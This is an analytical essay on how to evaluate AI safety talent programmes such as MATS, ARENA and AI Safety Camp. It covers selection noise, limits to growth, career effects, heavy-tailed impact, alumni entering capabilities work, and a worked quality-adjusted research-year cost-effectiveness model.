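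The analysis also tests a more distant outcome, later publication, in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*. Applications predicted fairly well which fellows would publish, but the analyst tested the predictions on the same small groups used to fit them, which makes them look more accurate than they are. The best predictor in the later cohorts was the reviewers' score for previous publications. A programme that relies on that score will tend to pick people who would have published anyway.

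Evidence from outside MATS suggests that first impressions are noisy too. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) describes an exercise in which an anonymous senior safety researcher listed 60 people they had met before 2021 who were junior and already motivated by AI safety. The researcher scored each person on a ten-point scale for how promising they had seemed at first and how promising they seemed now. The scores changed by 0.05 on average, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. Most scores lay between 5 and 8, so an individual's score could easily move by almost half that range. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

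The researcher doesn't take these numbers too seriously, having guessed the original impressions in retrospect. Hindsight probably pulled those guesses towards what happened later, in which case the real impressions were even noisier. But some of the changes must reflect people improving or losing interest, which no interviewer could have foreseen. The numbers also come from only one person's record of single meetings. Still, they illustrate how someone can be right about a group on average and quite wrong about who will stand out.

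To applicants, this noise can feel like luck. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes how one applicant joined the autumn 2026 cohort after scoring 435 out of 600 on a coding test, which seemed to be near the bottom of the range. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, as did two other fellowships. OpenAI's stream made them an offer after a 25-minute interview.

### What limits growth

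The obvious limit on how many fellows MATS can take is the number of mentors who meet its standard. The summer 2026 cohort had almost as many mentors as fellows, so doubling the number of fellows would mean finding many more mentors or giving each fellow less mentoring time. Many people are willing to mentor. In a comment on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd says the programme accepted 27% of the mentors who applied for winter 2026, down from 100% in summer 2022. In one round, expert advisers rated applicants out of ten, and MATS generally took those who scored at least 7, plus some between 5 and 7 to keep the research diverse. MATS could take more mentors by lowering that standard, but some of the work would probably get worse. Żurek concludes that the field as a whole is short of senior researchers who can mentor juniors.

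Staff time is another constraint. MATS's research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week, and Żurek finds that research managers are particularly hard to hire. According to Żurek, a few fellowships also now receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each and may lower the quality of selection. MATS has automated much of its application review. It has also started running three fellowships a year, which lets it grow without making any cohort bigger, though it still has to find mentors for the extra round.

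The supply of strong applicants is harder to judge. Żurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. This makes sense if they accept only applicants who meet an absolute quality bar, rather than filling a fixed number of places with the best applicants. An ML4Good organiser says that if perhaps 15 out of 100 applicants pass the bar, the camp runs for 15 people, though it could have run for 25 if 25 had passed. A grant for ten more places would add ten participants at a programme that turns away good people for lack of space. It would add none at a camp like this one, where the money would do more good if spent on advertising or on a camp in a region where nobody has recruited yet.

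People disagree about whether the quality of MATS participants has fallen as the programme has grown. Kidd says that its bar has risen with every programme for four years, and that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability have consistently increased. One critic replied that the quality of the median participant has obviously fallen, and that by the end of the programme half of the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought that quality had slipped slightly, but also remembered more "very incompetent people" in the earlier one. Another commenter suggested that people who had been interested in AI safety for years applied early on, so later, larger cohorts contain fewer of them.

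The unsigned analysis supports neither a clear rise nor a clear fall. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten in the four cohorts before summer 2026. That is mildly reassuring about growth, but different mentors rated each cohort, and they had chosen the fellows themselves. The critic also thinks that many mentors now care mainly about machine-learning skill, in which case ratings could stay steady even if fellows understood the risks less well than before.

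### When twice as many participants would have twice the impact

The formula for marginal impact depends on how much the next people admitted would differ from those already in, and this difference is smaller when selection predicts performance less well. Suppose MATS chose people purely by a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance. If it doubled its 126 offers by going further down the ranking, the second 126 people would on average perform about a third of a standard deviation worse than the first. A randomly chosen member of the second group would still outperform a randomly chosen member of the first about 40% of the time. If the correlation were 0.2, the difference in performance between the two groups would be hard to detect.

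MATS's summer waiting list is a good argument for moderate growth. Streams had ranked all 63 people on it, so the programme could have grown by half without taking anyone whom no mentor wanted. Doubling would have meant taking another 63 people whom no stream had ranked. Some of them were probably good, since streams with few places have little reason to rank everyone they like. But streams almost never ranked anyone from the bottom 30% of the final stage by application score.

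How many people to admit also depends on how unevenly impact is spread among participants and whether selectors can spot the best people in advance. The ML4Good organiser thinks that the top three participants in a camp often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and can't recall anyone rated in the bottom tenth at admission ending up in the top tenth. If selectors are that reliable, extra places add little, because the best people are already in. But the senior researcher found that one of the two best people had looked below average. If the best people look ordinary when they apply, each extra place is another chance of admitting one. Both accounts are impressions rather than proper tests, and a short camp may need different people from a research career, so it is hard to say which is the better guide.

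Some of the extra people a bigger cohort would admit would get in later anyway. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before, and that they made up 86 of the 188 ranked applicants whose history is known. A larger earlier cohort might have given people like these the fellowship a round or more sooner. That has some value, but less than a fellowship for someone who would never have had one.

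Doubling the number of participants should nearly double a programme's impact if the programme turns away many applicants about as good as those it accepts, can find equally good mentors or teachers for them, and isn't mostly admitting people who would soon get a similar place anyway. An online course with spare facilitators may well meet these conditions. A bootcamp that already takes everyone above its bar doesn't, and neither does a fellowship that can grow only by giving each fellow less time with a mentor.

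## Impact per participant: what a programme changes in a career

Nobody has a good estimate of A, the average difference a programme makes to the value of a participant's later work. MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards AI safety research, yet its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026) calls the organisation's understanding of its own impact "more qualitative than it should be". The job includes estimating the value of one additional fellow.

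A programme can change a career by teaching skills, introducing people to each other, giving them a credential, motivating them, letting them find out whether the work suits them, or helping them found an organisation. The benefits that AI Safety Camp ranks and ARENA's four aims cover most of these routes, but also include things that aren't changes in a career.

ARENA's first aim is to find strong participants, which a bootcamp can do very well before teaching begins. Selecting them raises impact per participant only if strong people gain more from the course than weaker ones would. Project results are valuable in themselves, but they have to be counted separately from any effect on participants' later work. They can also be hard to credit to one programme. For example, a paper on extracting paragraphs from a language model's internal activity began at the ninth AI Safety Camp and continued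 at SPAR, a remote mentoring programme.

### Skills

AI Safety Camp relies mainly on learning by doing. The first camps had little mentoring, because the organisers expected the first step to be easier in a group. According to *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, a mentor speeds things up but can't be essential, because the people who started the field had none. If learning by doing works, alumni should start and finish projects by themselves more often than similar people who have only read about the subject.

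ARENA has a fixed curriculum, which makes learning easier to measure. At its seventh bootcamp, in January and February 2026, ARENA asked all 29 participants to rate their confidence at the start and the end. The average rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of ten for analysing models' internal workings, from 4.0 to 7.0 for reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 for testing language models.

Some participants in ARENA's sixth bootcamp pointed out that people who learn a lot sometimes realise they knew less at the start than they thought, so their first rating was too high and hides some of their progress. ARENA therefore asked the next cohort how accurately they had rated their knowledge on arrival, and roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. This is mildly reassuring, but participants were still rating themselves at the end of a course they enjoyed very much. Better evidence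 would come from comparing their scores before and after the course, on tasks that someone outside ARENA sets and marks, with the scores of similar people who studied only ARENA's free online materials.

ARENA also asked participants how long it would have taken them to learn the material to the same proficiency on their own, without the bootcamp. The table gives the average answers in weeks, with those from ARENA's sixth bootcamp, in autumn 2025, for comparison.

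| Content | Weeks taught | Self-study estimate, seventh bootcamp (29 people) | Self-study estimate, sixth bootcamp (27 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Analysing the inside of models | 1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Testing language models | 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4 | 9.4 | 10.8 |

At the seventh bootcamp, the average saving was 5.4 weeks, or about three years for all 29 people together. (This is slightly rough, because six of them skipped the optional first week but still count towards its average.)

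Those three years are study time, and nobody knows how much safety work they will lead to. Learning the material five weeks sooner achieves little if someone then spends five weeks longer looking for a job, and ARENA describes the job market as highly competitive. People studying alone might also have skipped the parts they didn't need. On the other hand, the question doesn't account for people who would never have finished on their own. One participant wrote, "I don't think I would have succeeded remotely." Without the bootcamp, someone like that may never have learned the material, and an estimate in weeks can't reflect that difference.

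### Contacts and credentials

The organiser of AI Safety Camp thinks the camp became a worse place to meet people when it moved online, because most participants are too busy with their own project to spend time with other teams. Participants still get to know their own teammates well over three months. Project leads may gain the most, since the camp finds them collaborators they would have struggled to find alone. Most teams stop working together when the camp ends, but a few continue, and one became AI Standards Lab.

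ARENA relies on its location, a shared office in London where participants have lunch with working researchers. Of the 29 people asked how valuable it was to be there, 26 gave it ten out of ten and the other three gave it nine. These scores show that people liked being there, but they are too uniform to show whom it helped or how. A more informative result is that four people were in hiring processes by the end, and one of them said this came directly from being at ARENA.

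If contacts matter, many of alumni's later co-authors, co-founders and employers should be people they met through the programme. Alumni should also be able to say which introduction led to which job. For example, Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that Kaufman would probably not have got the job without a conversation with Buck Shlegeris at a student retreat.

Neither the camp nor ARENA lists credentials as a separate aim, but when MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 30 said the fellowship strengthened their CV, almost as many as the 32 who said it improved their skills. A credential can get someone a job even if the programme taught them nothing, because employers trust the selection process. If credentials work this way, employers should interview alumni more often than equally able applicants who didn't take part, and this advantage should shrink once alumni have their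 own track record.

The credential is worth more to the alumnus than to the field, since somebody else might have done the job equally well. The field still benefits, because employers spend less time screening applicants and may hire a good person they would otherwise have overlooked.

### Motivation and testing fit

Bergal speculates that programmes and events, especially in-person ones, often lead people who had previously engaged with the subject in "a fairly abstract or detached way" to seriously consider a career change. Encouragement may be a large part of this. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that students in Harvard's AI safety group had believed in him and reminded him to apply for things. He thinks this made him much more likely to do a bootcamp at Redwood Research.

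When asked for the most valuable thing they had gained from ARENA, 14 of the 29 participants mentioned skills, 12 mentioned contacts, and 12 mentioned the confidence to take on technical safety work. Their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose only from 8.3 to 8.7 out of ten, since most had arrived nearly convinced. At ARENA's sixth bootcamp, it had risen from 7.7 to 8.4.

Participants' enthusiasm on the last day of a course is weak evidence that it will change their careers. Stronger evidence would be that they applied for jobs they had thought were out of reach, turned down better-paid work elsewhere and were still in the field a few years later.

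AI Safety Camp's organiser ranks testing fit fourth and admits to not thinking about it much. One alumnus didn't feel clever enough for AI safety research but wanted to try it before giving up, joined the sixth camp, and is now a full-time researcher. A trial is also useful when it shows someone that research isn't for them. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that she wasn't interested in research, and later founded The Curve, a conference that brings together people with different views on AI. A programme that helped someone reach the same conclusion in a few weeks would save them time, but the outcome would count as a failure if the programme were judged by how many alumni have research jobs.

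ARENA suggests that the rise in participants' average confidence shows that the bootcamp helps them test their fit. The average can't show this, because a good test should make some people more confident and others less, and these changes could cancel out. To find out whether the bootcamp had this effect, ARENA would have to publish how each person's answer changed and check whether those who became less confident chose other work.

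### Founding an organisation

Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research agenda, run experiments and find the first members of his team. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the research organisation Timaeus, thinks that something like its agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

If a programme helps people found organisations, the founders should have met or formed their plans there, and the organisations should still be doing useful work some years later. Even then, not all of their staff's work would be additional. Suppose a new organisation employs 20 people, of whom 15 would otherwise have done equally good safety work elsewhere. It has added five people to the field, plus any gain from the other 15 working together. Hobbhahn also credits personal grants, advice from people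 in the San Francisco Bay Area and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital, so MATS may have been necessary for Apollo but not sufficient.

### Conversion and acceleration

Any of these routes can lead to conversion or to acceleration, where someone enters AI safety work, or becomes good at it, sooner than they otherwise would have. Converting someone who then works in the field for ten years adds ten working years, so it is worth as much as accelerating 20 people by six months each. It is also worth more than three times all the study time that ARENA's 29 participants thought they had saved, even if every week saved became a week of safety work.

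People's own accounts include both. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, moved into AI safety through PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* describes the move as having "high counterfactual value". That sounds like a conversion, although someone who applies for an AI safety fellowship is already considering the field and might have found another way in. Catherine Brewer guesses that being around people in Oxford who were thinking about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have got into the field eventually, but that a grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster.

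MATS aims mainly at acceleration. Ryan Kidd says that its goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that this is why it chooses the strongest applicants. This makes placement figures hard to interpret, because the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have found a job in the field without MATS.

Starting six months earlier can add more than a beginner's half-year of work. If someone's work improves with experience and they stop at a fixed date, an earlier start makes them six months more experienced at every point in their career. The total gain then equals the output of their last half-year, which is their best. An early start may also lead to other opportunities. Brewer's six months led her to a summer fellowship that she might otherwise have missed.

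The advantage of conversion also shrinks if little time is left for the work to matter. If only three years remain, a conversion adds at most three years, so it is worth at most six accelerations of six months instead of 20. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half of the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If that is right, many new researchers will contribute very little as researchers, however long they stay. Another commenter replied that little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research anyway. The first commenter agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

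A single follow-up can't distinguish conversion from acceleration. Suppose a programme brings one person into the field two years early and converts another. A year later, both have AI safety jobs that they would not have had without it. The two cases can be told apart only after two years, when the first person would have entered the field anyway. The gap in employment between participants and otherwise similar people should therefore close over time if a programme mostly accelerates people, and last if it mostly converts them.

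### When a few participants account for most of the impact

Impact is heavy-tailed when a few participants account for most of the total. The ML4Good organiser thinks the top three people in a camp of 15 often have more impact than the other twelve combined, which would mean they average more than four times the impact of the others. Someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a community-building charity, has suggested a much more uneven split, in which one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of the total. That person would have about 59 times the average impact of the rest.

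This makes averages unreliable. Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of gaining 100 units from a programme, perhaps by founding an important organisation, and otherwise gains 1. The true average is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1, or about 6. Cohorts of 15 would look like this:

| People who gain 100 units | Chance | Average in that cohort | Median in that cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 1.0 | 1 |
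| One | 37% | 7.6 | 1 |
| Two | 13% | 14.2 | 1 |
| Three or more | 4% | 20.8 or more | 1 |

The programme is equally good in every row, but a funder who looked at only one cohort would have a 46% chance of underestimating its impact about sixfold and a 17% chance of overestimating it more than twofold. Even an average over 20 cohorts would typically be wrong by about a fifth, and few programmes run that many cohorts without changing.

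The median, the gain of the person in the middle, underestimates the total, even though it is consistently 1. Multiplying it by 15 participants gives 15 units, when the expected total is about 89. Medians can also rank programmes wrongly. A programme that gave each of its 15 participants exactly 2 units would have twice the median but only about a third of the expected impact. A survey of what the typical participant gained is useful for improving teaching, but not for estimating the total.

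The most impressive alumni aren't necessarily the people whom a programme changed most. Suppose an exceptional researcher does work worth 10 units a year and an ordinary one does work worth 1. Bringing the exceptional researcher in six months early adds 5 units, while converting the ordinary one for ten years adds 10. The ML4Good organiser's impression is about whose work matters most, and that is a different thing from whose work would otherwise not have happened. (If exceptional people are also easy to spot, they will rarely be near the admission threshold, so a study of applicants close to it would say little about them.)

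An estimate for a whole cohort can depend on one counterfactual. If Hobbhahn is right that Apollo would never have existed without MATS, Apollo may account for a large part of what MATS achieved in early 2023. If he would have founded something similar a year later anyway, MATS deserves credit for only about a year of Apollo's work. Organisers should investigate their few biggest successes individually, including by asking co-founders and early funders, because a slightly better estimate of the average impact on everyone else would hardly change the result.

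### Alumni who make AI more capable

Some alumni join teams that make AI systems more capable, which could lead to dangerous systems sooner. Critics were already accusing programmes of encouraging this in 2023, and Kidd (2023) called it a real and important concern in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. A reader of Bergal's post raised it again in March 2026, asking to what extent capacity-building moves people into capabilities work.

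Another reader replied with a made-up example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The number of safety researchers grows by 50% and the number of capabilities researchers by 5%, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which the reader considered much better. The reasoning is that one more person makes a bigger difference in safety because it is the more neglected field.

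The ratio can be misleading, however. If MATS sent 500 people into safety and 5,000 into capabilities, the ratio would still be 10:1, but the number of people working to make AI more capable would grow by half. Anyone who thinks the main danger is the speed of progress would consider that a disaster.

The same reader pointed out that far fewer than half of MATS alumni go into capabilities. In the 2024 survey the reader cited, 49% of alumni had jobs or internships in alignment and 1.4% in capabilities, or about three in capabilities for every 100 in alignment. The capabilities figure is fragile because it appears to represent one person. MATS listed three alumni in capabilities work but left two out of its statistics because they had responded late. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another was at an incubator for "AI safety-boosting startups", which many people would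 count as safety work.

Kidd then gave a newer, less favourable figure. MATS's long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. He still thinks the balance is very favourable, because he thinks one new safety researcher of median quality probably offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though he doesn't think an estimate of ten would be crazy.

The value of an 8:1 ratio of safety to capabilities alumni depends on the weight given to each kind of work. If the benefit from one safety alumnus counts as 1 and the harm from one capabilities alumnus counts as w, the net effect of nine alumni is 8 − w.

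| Harm from one capabilities alumnus (w) | Net effect of nine alumni |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (one safety researcher offsets 100) | +7.99 |
| 0.1 (one offsets ten) | +7.9 |
| 1 | +7 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 20 | −12 |

With 10,000 people in capabilities and 1,000 in safety, w is 0.1 if 1% growth in capabilities research does as much harm as 1% growth in safety research does good. A critic who concludes that MATS does harm on balance has to believe that w is above 8, 80 times as high. That is a demanding position, but some people come close to it because they think most current safety research is nearly useless or every month of delay is extremely valuable. More precise data on alumni's jobs wouldn't settle the disagreement, since 8:1 and 30:1 both look excellent if w is 0.1 and both look bad if w is 50.

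The jobs can be hard to classify. A third reader argued that some safety research speeds up capabilities by making present-day models more reliable, but does not help to control much more powerful systems. If so, some of the eight alumni in safety roles should be counted as working on capabilities. The 8:1 figure also describes where people went, rather than what MATS changed. MATS selects people with strong machine-learning skills, and some of them would have worked on capabilities without it. If two in every nine would have done so and only one now does, MATS has reduced the number of people working on capabilities.

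One commenter in the same discussion made a more serious criticism, that capacity-building by people worried about existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought capacity-building has probably been strongly net negative so far if those companies count, though it wasn't clear whether to count them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this wasn't obvious but was "pretty plausible". Habryka argued that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits equally broadly, including a long public record of taking the problem seriously and a community that others now consult about what to do. Habryka thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Bergal found the charge unpersuasive for similar reasons and added two more. Bergal thinks that without the movement, the world would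 have gained little extra time and would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. Bergal also thinks capacity-building probably adds much less to AI progress today than it did in the past, because so much money and interest now flow into AI for other reasons.

Bergal's last point is the most relevant to a funder, who can't undo the founding of OpenAI and is deciding only about the next cohort. But the history shows that harm can be heavy-tailed too. One alumnus who founds a leading AI company could do enough harm to outweigh the good done by hundreds who take ordinary safety jobs, and a ratio that counts each person once would not reflect that difference.

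By Habryka's rough test, a programme will do harm if it mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, and good if it mostly sends them to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. By this test, two programmes with the same 8:1 ratio could have opposite effects, depending on which employers their alumni join.

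## A worked model: quality-adjusted research years

The most explicit published attempt to calculate impact per participant is a model that the Center for AI Safety commissioned in 2023 and used to evaluate seven programmes. The Center described the results in two detailed analyses. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers programmes for high-school and university students, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers events for people who already work in machine learning. The figures are now historical, since they rest on budgets and opinions from mid-2023 and the Center had already discontinued one of the programmes. But the model is still the best illustration of how much a funder has to assume to turn a headcount into an estimate of impact.

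### The unit and its weights

The model measures impact in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers. The definition assumes that the scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now rather than later, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with inputs designed to mislead them).

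Three weights convert other people's work into this unit:

- **Scientist-equivalence** compares roles. The Center counts an hour of a professor's research as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of an hour.
- **Ability** compares people in the same role. Someone with an ability of 2 produces in an hour what an average researcher produces in two.
- **Relevance** compares topics. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, gets a weight of 10. Research on making AI systems averse to power gets 100, and topics that the Center thinks have little to do with safety get 0.

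Because the weights multiply, researchers' QARYs can differ greatly. An exceptional scientist with an ability of 10 who works on trojans produces 100 QARYs in a year, while an average engineer who works on adversarial robustness produces 0.1.

### The formula

A participant's QARYs are the product of seven factors, added up over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × s × a × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

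| Symbol | Factor |
|---|---|
| h(t) | Research labour in year t, where 1 is 2,000 hours a year |
| s | Scientist-equivalence |
| a | Ability |
| r(t) | Relevance of the person's research topic |
| p(t) | Productivity compared with the person's own peak |
| d(t) | Time discount, which makes later research count for less |
| k(t) | Probability that the person still works in AI |

The Center treats scientist-equivalence and ability as constant over time, so s and a can also go outside the integral.

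The next step is to calculate each figure twice, once for a world with the programme and once for a world without it. If Nⱼ is the number of participants of type j (undergraduates and PhD students, for instance) and Qⱼ is the average QARYs of a participant of that type, then

benefit = Σⱼ Nⱼ × (Qⱼ with the programme − Qⱼ without it)

This is the product formula, with a separate average for each type of participant. Cost-effectiveness is the benefit divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

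### One course from inputs to result

ML Safety Scholars (MLSS) was a summer course in machine-learning safety that the Center ran for undergraduates and later discontinued. Its budget in the model is $330,000, of which about $4,800 is fixed and the rest grows with the number of students. A calculation in *Parameters*, a guide to the model's code, comes to about $5,900 per student, so the budget pays for about 55 students.

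The Center starts with a deliberately crude assumption about what each student gains. Every student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and does research from year 2 to year 60. With the course, they work on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1. Without it, they work on something with a relevance of 0. The gain per student is therefore

0.02 × 58 years × (1 − 0) = 1.16 QARYs

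or about 64 QARYs for the whole course. The Center then replaces the crude assumptions in three stages.

| Stage | What changes | QARYs for the whole course |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 55 students at 1.16 each | 64 |
| Careers and roles | Chances of each career step replace the flat 2% | 90 |
| Ability and relevance | Average ability of 0.9, and estimated topics with and without the course | 340 |
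| Time | Productivity, people leaving AI, and the discount | 6.4 |

The career steps are pursuing safety research seriously (for example, by getting a relevant internship), getting into a top PhD programme, and finding a job at a strong research institution, with or without a PhD. The Center values someone who finishes a PhD at about 0.67 scientists on average. Much of this could come from a small chance of a very valuable job, since a 5% chance of becoming a professor would add 0.5.

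In the third stage the benefit rises almost fourfold, even though the students are slightly less able than the average researcher. The increase must come from relevance, and it is modest by this model's standards. According to the student analysis, MLSS scores badly mainly because students' later topics change only slightly.

The last stage removes about 98% of the benefit, mostly through the discount. The Center values research one year from now 20% less than research today, so 58 years of research starting in two years are worth only 2.9 years of research today. If the student does a PhD first and starts in eight years, the remaining 52 years are worth only 0.75 years.

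The final benefit of 6.4 QARYs for $330,000 is about 19 QARYs per $1 million. Per student, that is 0.12 QARYs, or roughly six weeks of an average scientist's time, for about $6,000.

### The results for all the programmes

The two analyses give costs and benefits for each programme and for two hypothetical grants that pay researchers directly. The table adds the cost and benefit per participant. For the student programmes, the number of participants used is the first-stage benefit divided by 1.16.

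| Programme | Cost | Cost per participant | QARYs per participant | Total QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | $80,000 | 0.4 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | $6,000 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | $250,000 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | $2,300 | 0.3 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | $500,000 | 84 | 84 | 170 |
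| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | $2,100 | 0.7 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | $300 | 0.1 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | $200 | 0.6 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | $15 | 0.5 | 150 | 29,000 |

Atlas was a ten-day programme for selected high-school students, with a scholarship. The student group is a composite of several expensive, intensive groups at top universities. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition. The workshop and social took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

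In the model, the social is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, almost entirely because it costs less per participant. Among the seven actual programmes, the benefit per participant varies about sixfold, from 0.12 QARYs for MLSS to 0.7 for the stipends, while the cost per participant varies more than 5,000-fold. The top of the ranking therefore depends on whether someone who attends the social gains as much as a student on an $80,000 fellowship.

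The Center counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than about five minutes, which makes its high estimate per guest sound implausible. The estimate is high for two reasons. Many guests were professors, so the average guest counts as more than two scientists. Guests also already had research careers, so any effect on their work would start at once, whereas most Atlas students would need a decade to get that far. The Center assumes that the social raised the relevance of guests' later research by about 0.05. This would happen if one guest in 200, or one or two of the roughly 300, moved permanently from an irrelevant topic to trojans.

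Nobody checked whether those one or two people exist. If they don't, the social achieved nothing by this measure. But the social would still be better value than paying a scientist even if its estimate were 100 times too high. I read the result as a good reason to spend $5,200 on a social, and as very weak evidence that socials are better than workshops.

A reader of the professional analysis asked the Center how it had estimated the number of people who change topic for this comparison. The Center replied that this estimate has little effect on the ranking, because the assumed effects on relevance differ only about twofold between events, while cost per participant differs about twentyfold. The reader was not convinced, since the twofold difference is itself a guess. The objection is reasonable. The social beats the workshop by a factor of about nine, so the order would reverse if the workshop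 had ten times the assumed effect on each participant. People counted as attending the workshop only if they engaged with at least one complete presentation, which could easily influence them more than a few minutes at a party.

The stipends do better than MLSS for more varied reasons. They cost about a third as much per student, the students' career prospects contribute another factor of about three, and ability and relevance contribute a factor of almost two. However, stipends go to students who already have a link to a research opportunity, so the benefit depends on how many would have taken it without the money.

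Atlas's low score also needs qualifying, because it was mainly a rationality programme with some AI safety content, and the Center counted only its benefits for technical safety research. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the model's inputs, so the Center tried to err on the side of optimism where it was very unsure. Even so, Atlas would need to be about 36 times as cost-effective as estimated to match paying a scientist, so its cost was a problem if the aim was safety research.

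The Center also modelled changes to the events. Cutting the workshop's prize money by $75,000 lowers the benefit from 360 to 250 QARYs but raises cost-effectiveness from 3,300 to 7,000 QARYs per $1 million. The last $75,000 therefore buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average but still far better than paying a scientist. A hypothetical prize for research on power aversion, with $15,000 less in award money than the trojan competition, would produce 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, compared with the competition's 390. Most of that improvement comes from the Center's view that power aversion is ten times as relevant as trojans.

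### How much later research is worth

The 20% discount means that each year's delay multiplies the value of research by 0.8. After eight years the multiplier is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so one research year today is worth about six done eight years from now. Eight years is roughly how long someone about to start their third year of university would take to finish a PhD. At a discount of 30%, which the Center also considers plausible, one research year today would be worth about 17.

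The Center argues for a high discount on the grounds that research fields often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher can influence everyone who joins later. It thinks that if work on the internal mechanisms of models had started a year earlier, that area might have had 20% more researchers by 2023. A simple calculation gives a similar rate. If the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field, and the field grows by 20% a year, each researcher's year loses about 17% of its value annually. McAleese's later estimate of 21% annual growth in technical staff is close to the growth rate assumed here.

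No field grows at that rate for 60 years, but this hardly affects the results because the discount makes the later decades almost worthless. Half the value of a career that starts today comes from its first three years, and 90% comes from its first ten.

Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts, in which case later work could be worth more. The Center replies that existing language models already show some forms of deception and power-seeking, so researchers can study these problems in miniature. It also expects work on benchmarks and evaluations to remain useful even if AI systems change a lot. This is a good argument that research today is valuable, but it doesn't establish that research next year is worth 20% less.

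Someone with the opposite preference might think research becomes 20% more valuable every year, which would make one research year today worth 0.23 research years eight years later. The two views differ 26-fold on the value of that later year, much more than the gap between most neighbouring programmes in the table.

Students do most of their research later than professionals, so a high discount favours events for professionals. In the published results, the stipends produce 18,000 QARYs per $1 million before the adjustments for time, and the trojan competition produces 5,500. After the adjustments, the competition is slightly ahead, with 390 to the stipends' 340. The adjustments also account for changes in productivity and people leaving AI, but the discount has the largest effect. If later research is worth enough more than current research, the stipends overtake the social as the best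 programme.

The discount also affects the ranking of the student programmes. The student group does best at very high discounts, because some of its members are already doing PhDs and will produce research soon. It ties for last place at very low discounts. The three professional events stay in the same order whatever the discount, since they all aim to affect research immediately.

A funder should therefore choose a discount rate before comparing a student course with a professional workshop. The rate depends partly on when the funder expects advanced AI to arrive. If they expect it before today's undergraduates finish their training, the rate should be much higher than 20%.

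### Who chose the numbers

The inputs come from surveys of people who ran such programmes and from the Center's own staff. The Center calls them "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". Most were second-hand and took only "a short moment of thought". The Center then adjusted them for consistency and to reconcile its staff's beliefs with outsiders'.

Relevance is the most contentious input. To estimate it, the Center asked organisers which topics they thought participants worked on before and after a programme, then applied its own view of how much each topic matters. For the trojan competition, it assumed that half of the scientists' research was already on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half was on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It then assumed that the competition shifted 2% of research towards trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. (The arithmetic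 works if the 2% applies to the half that was on other topics.) The long-term benefit therefore depends on a difference of 0.1 between two averages that are both guesses.

The Center says this is "not a robust method". It recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. That would show whether people changed topic, but not how much each topic matters. According to both analyses, two plausible views about relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of 1,000. This is a much bigger problem than the usual compounding of errors when estimates are multiplied, because informed people disagree about which research is useful at all.

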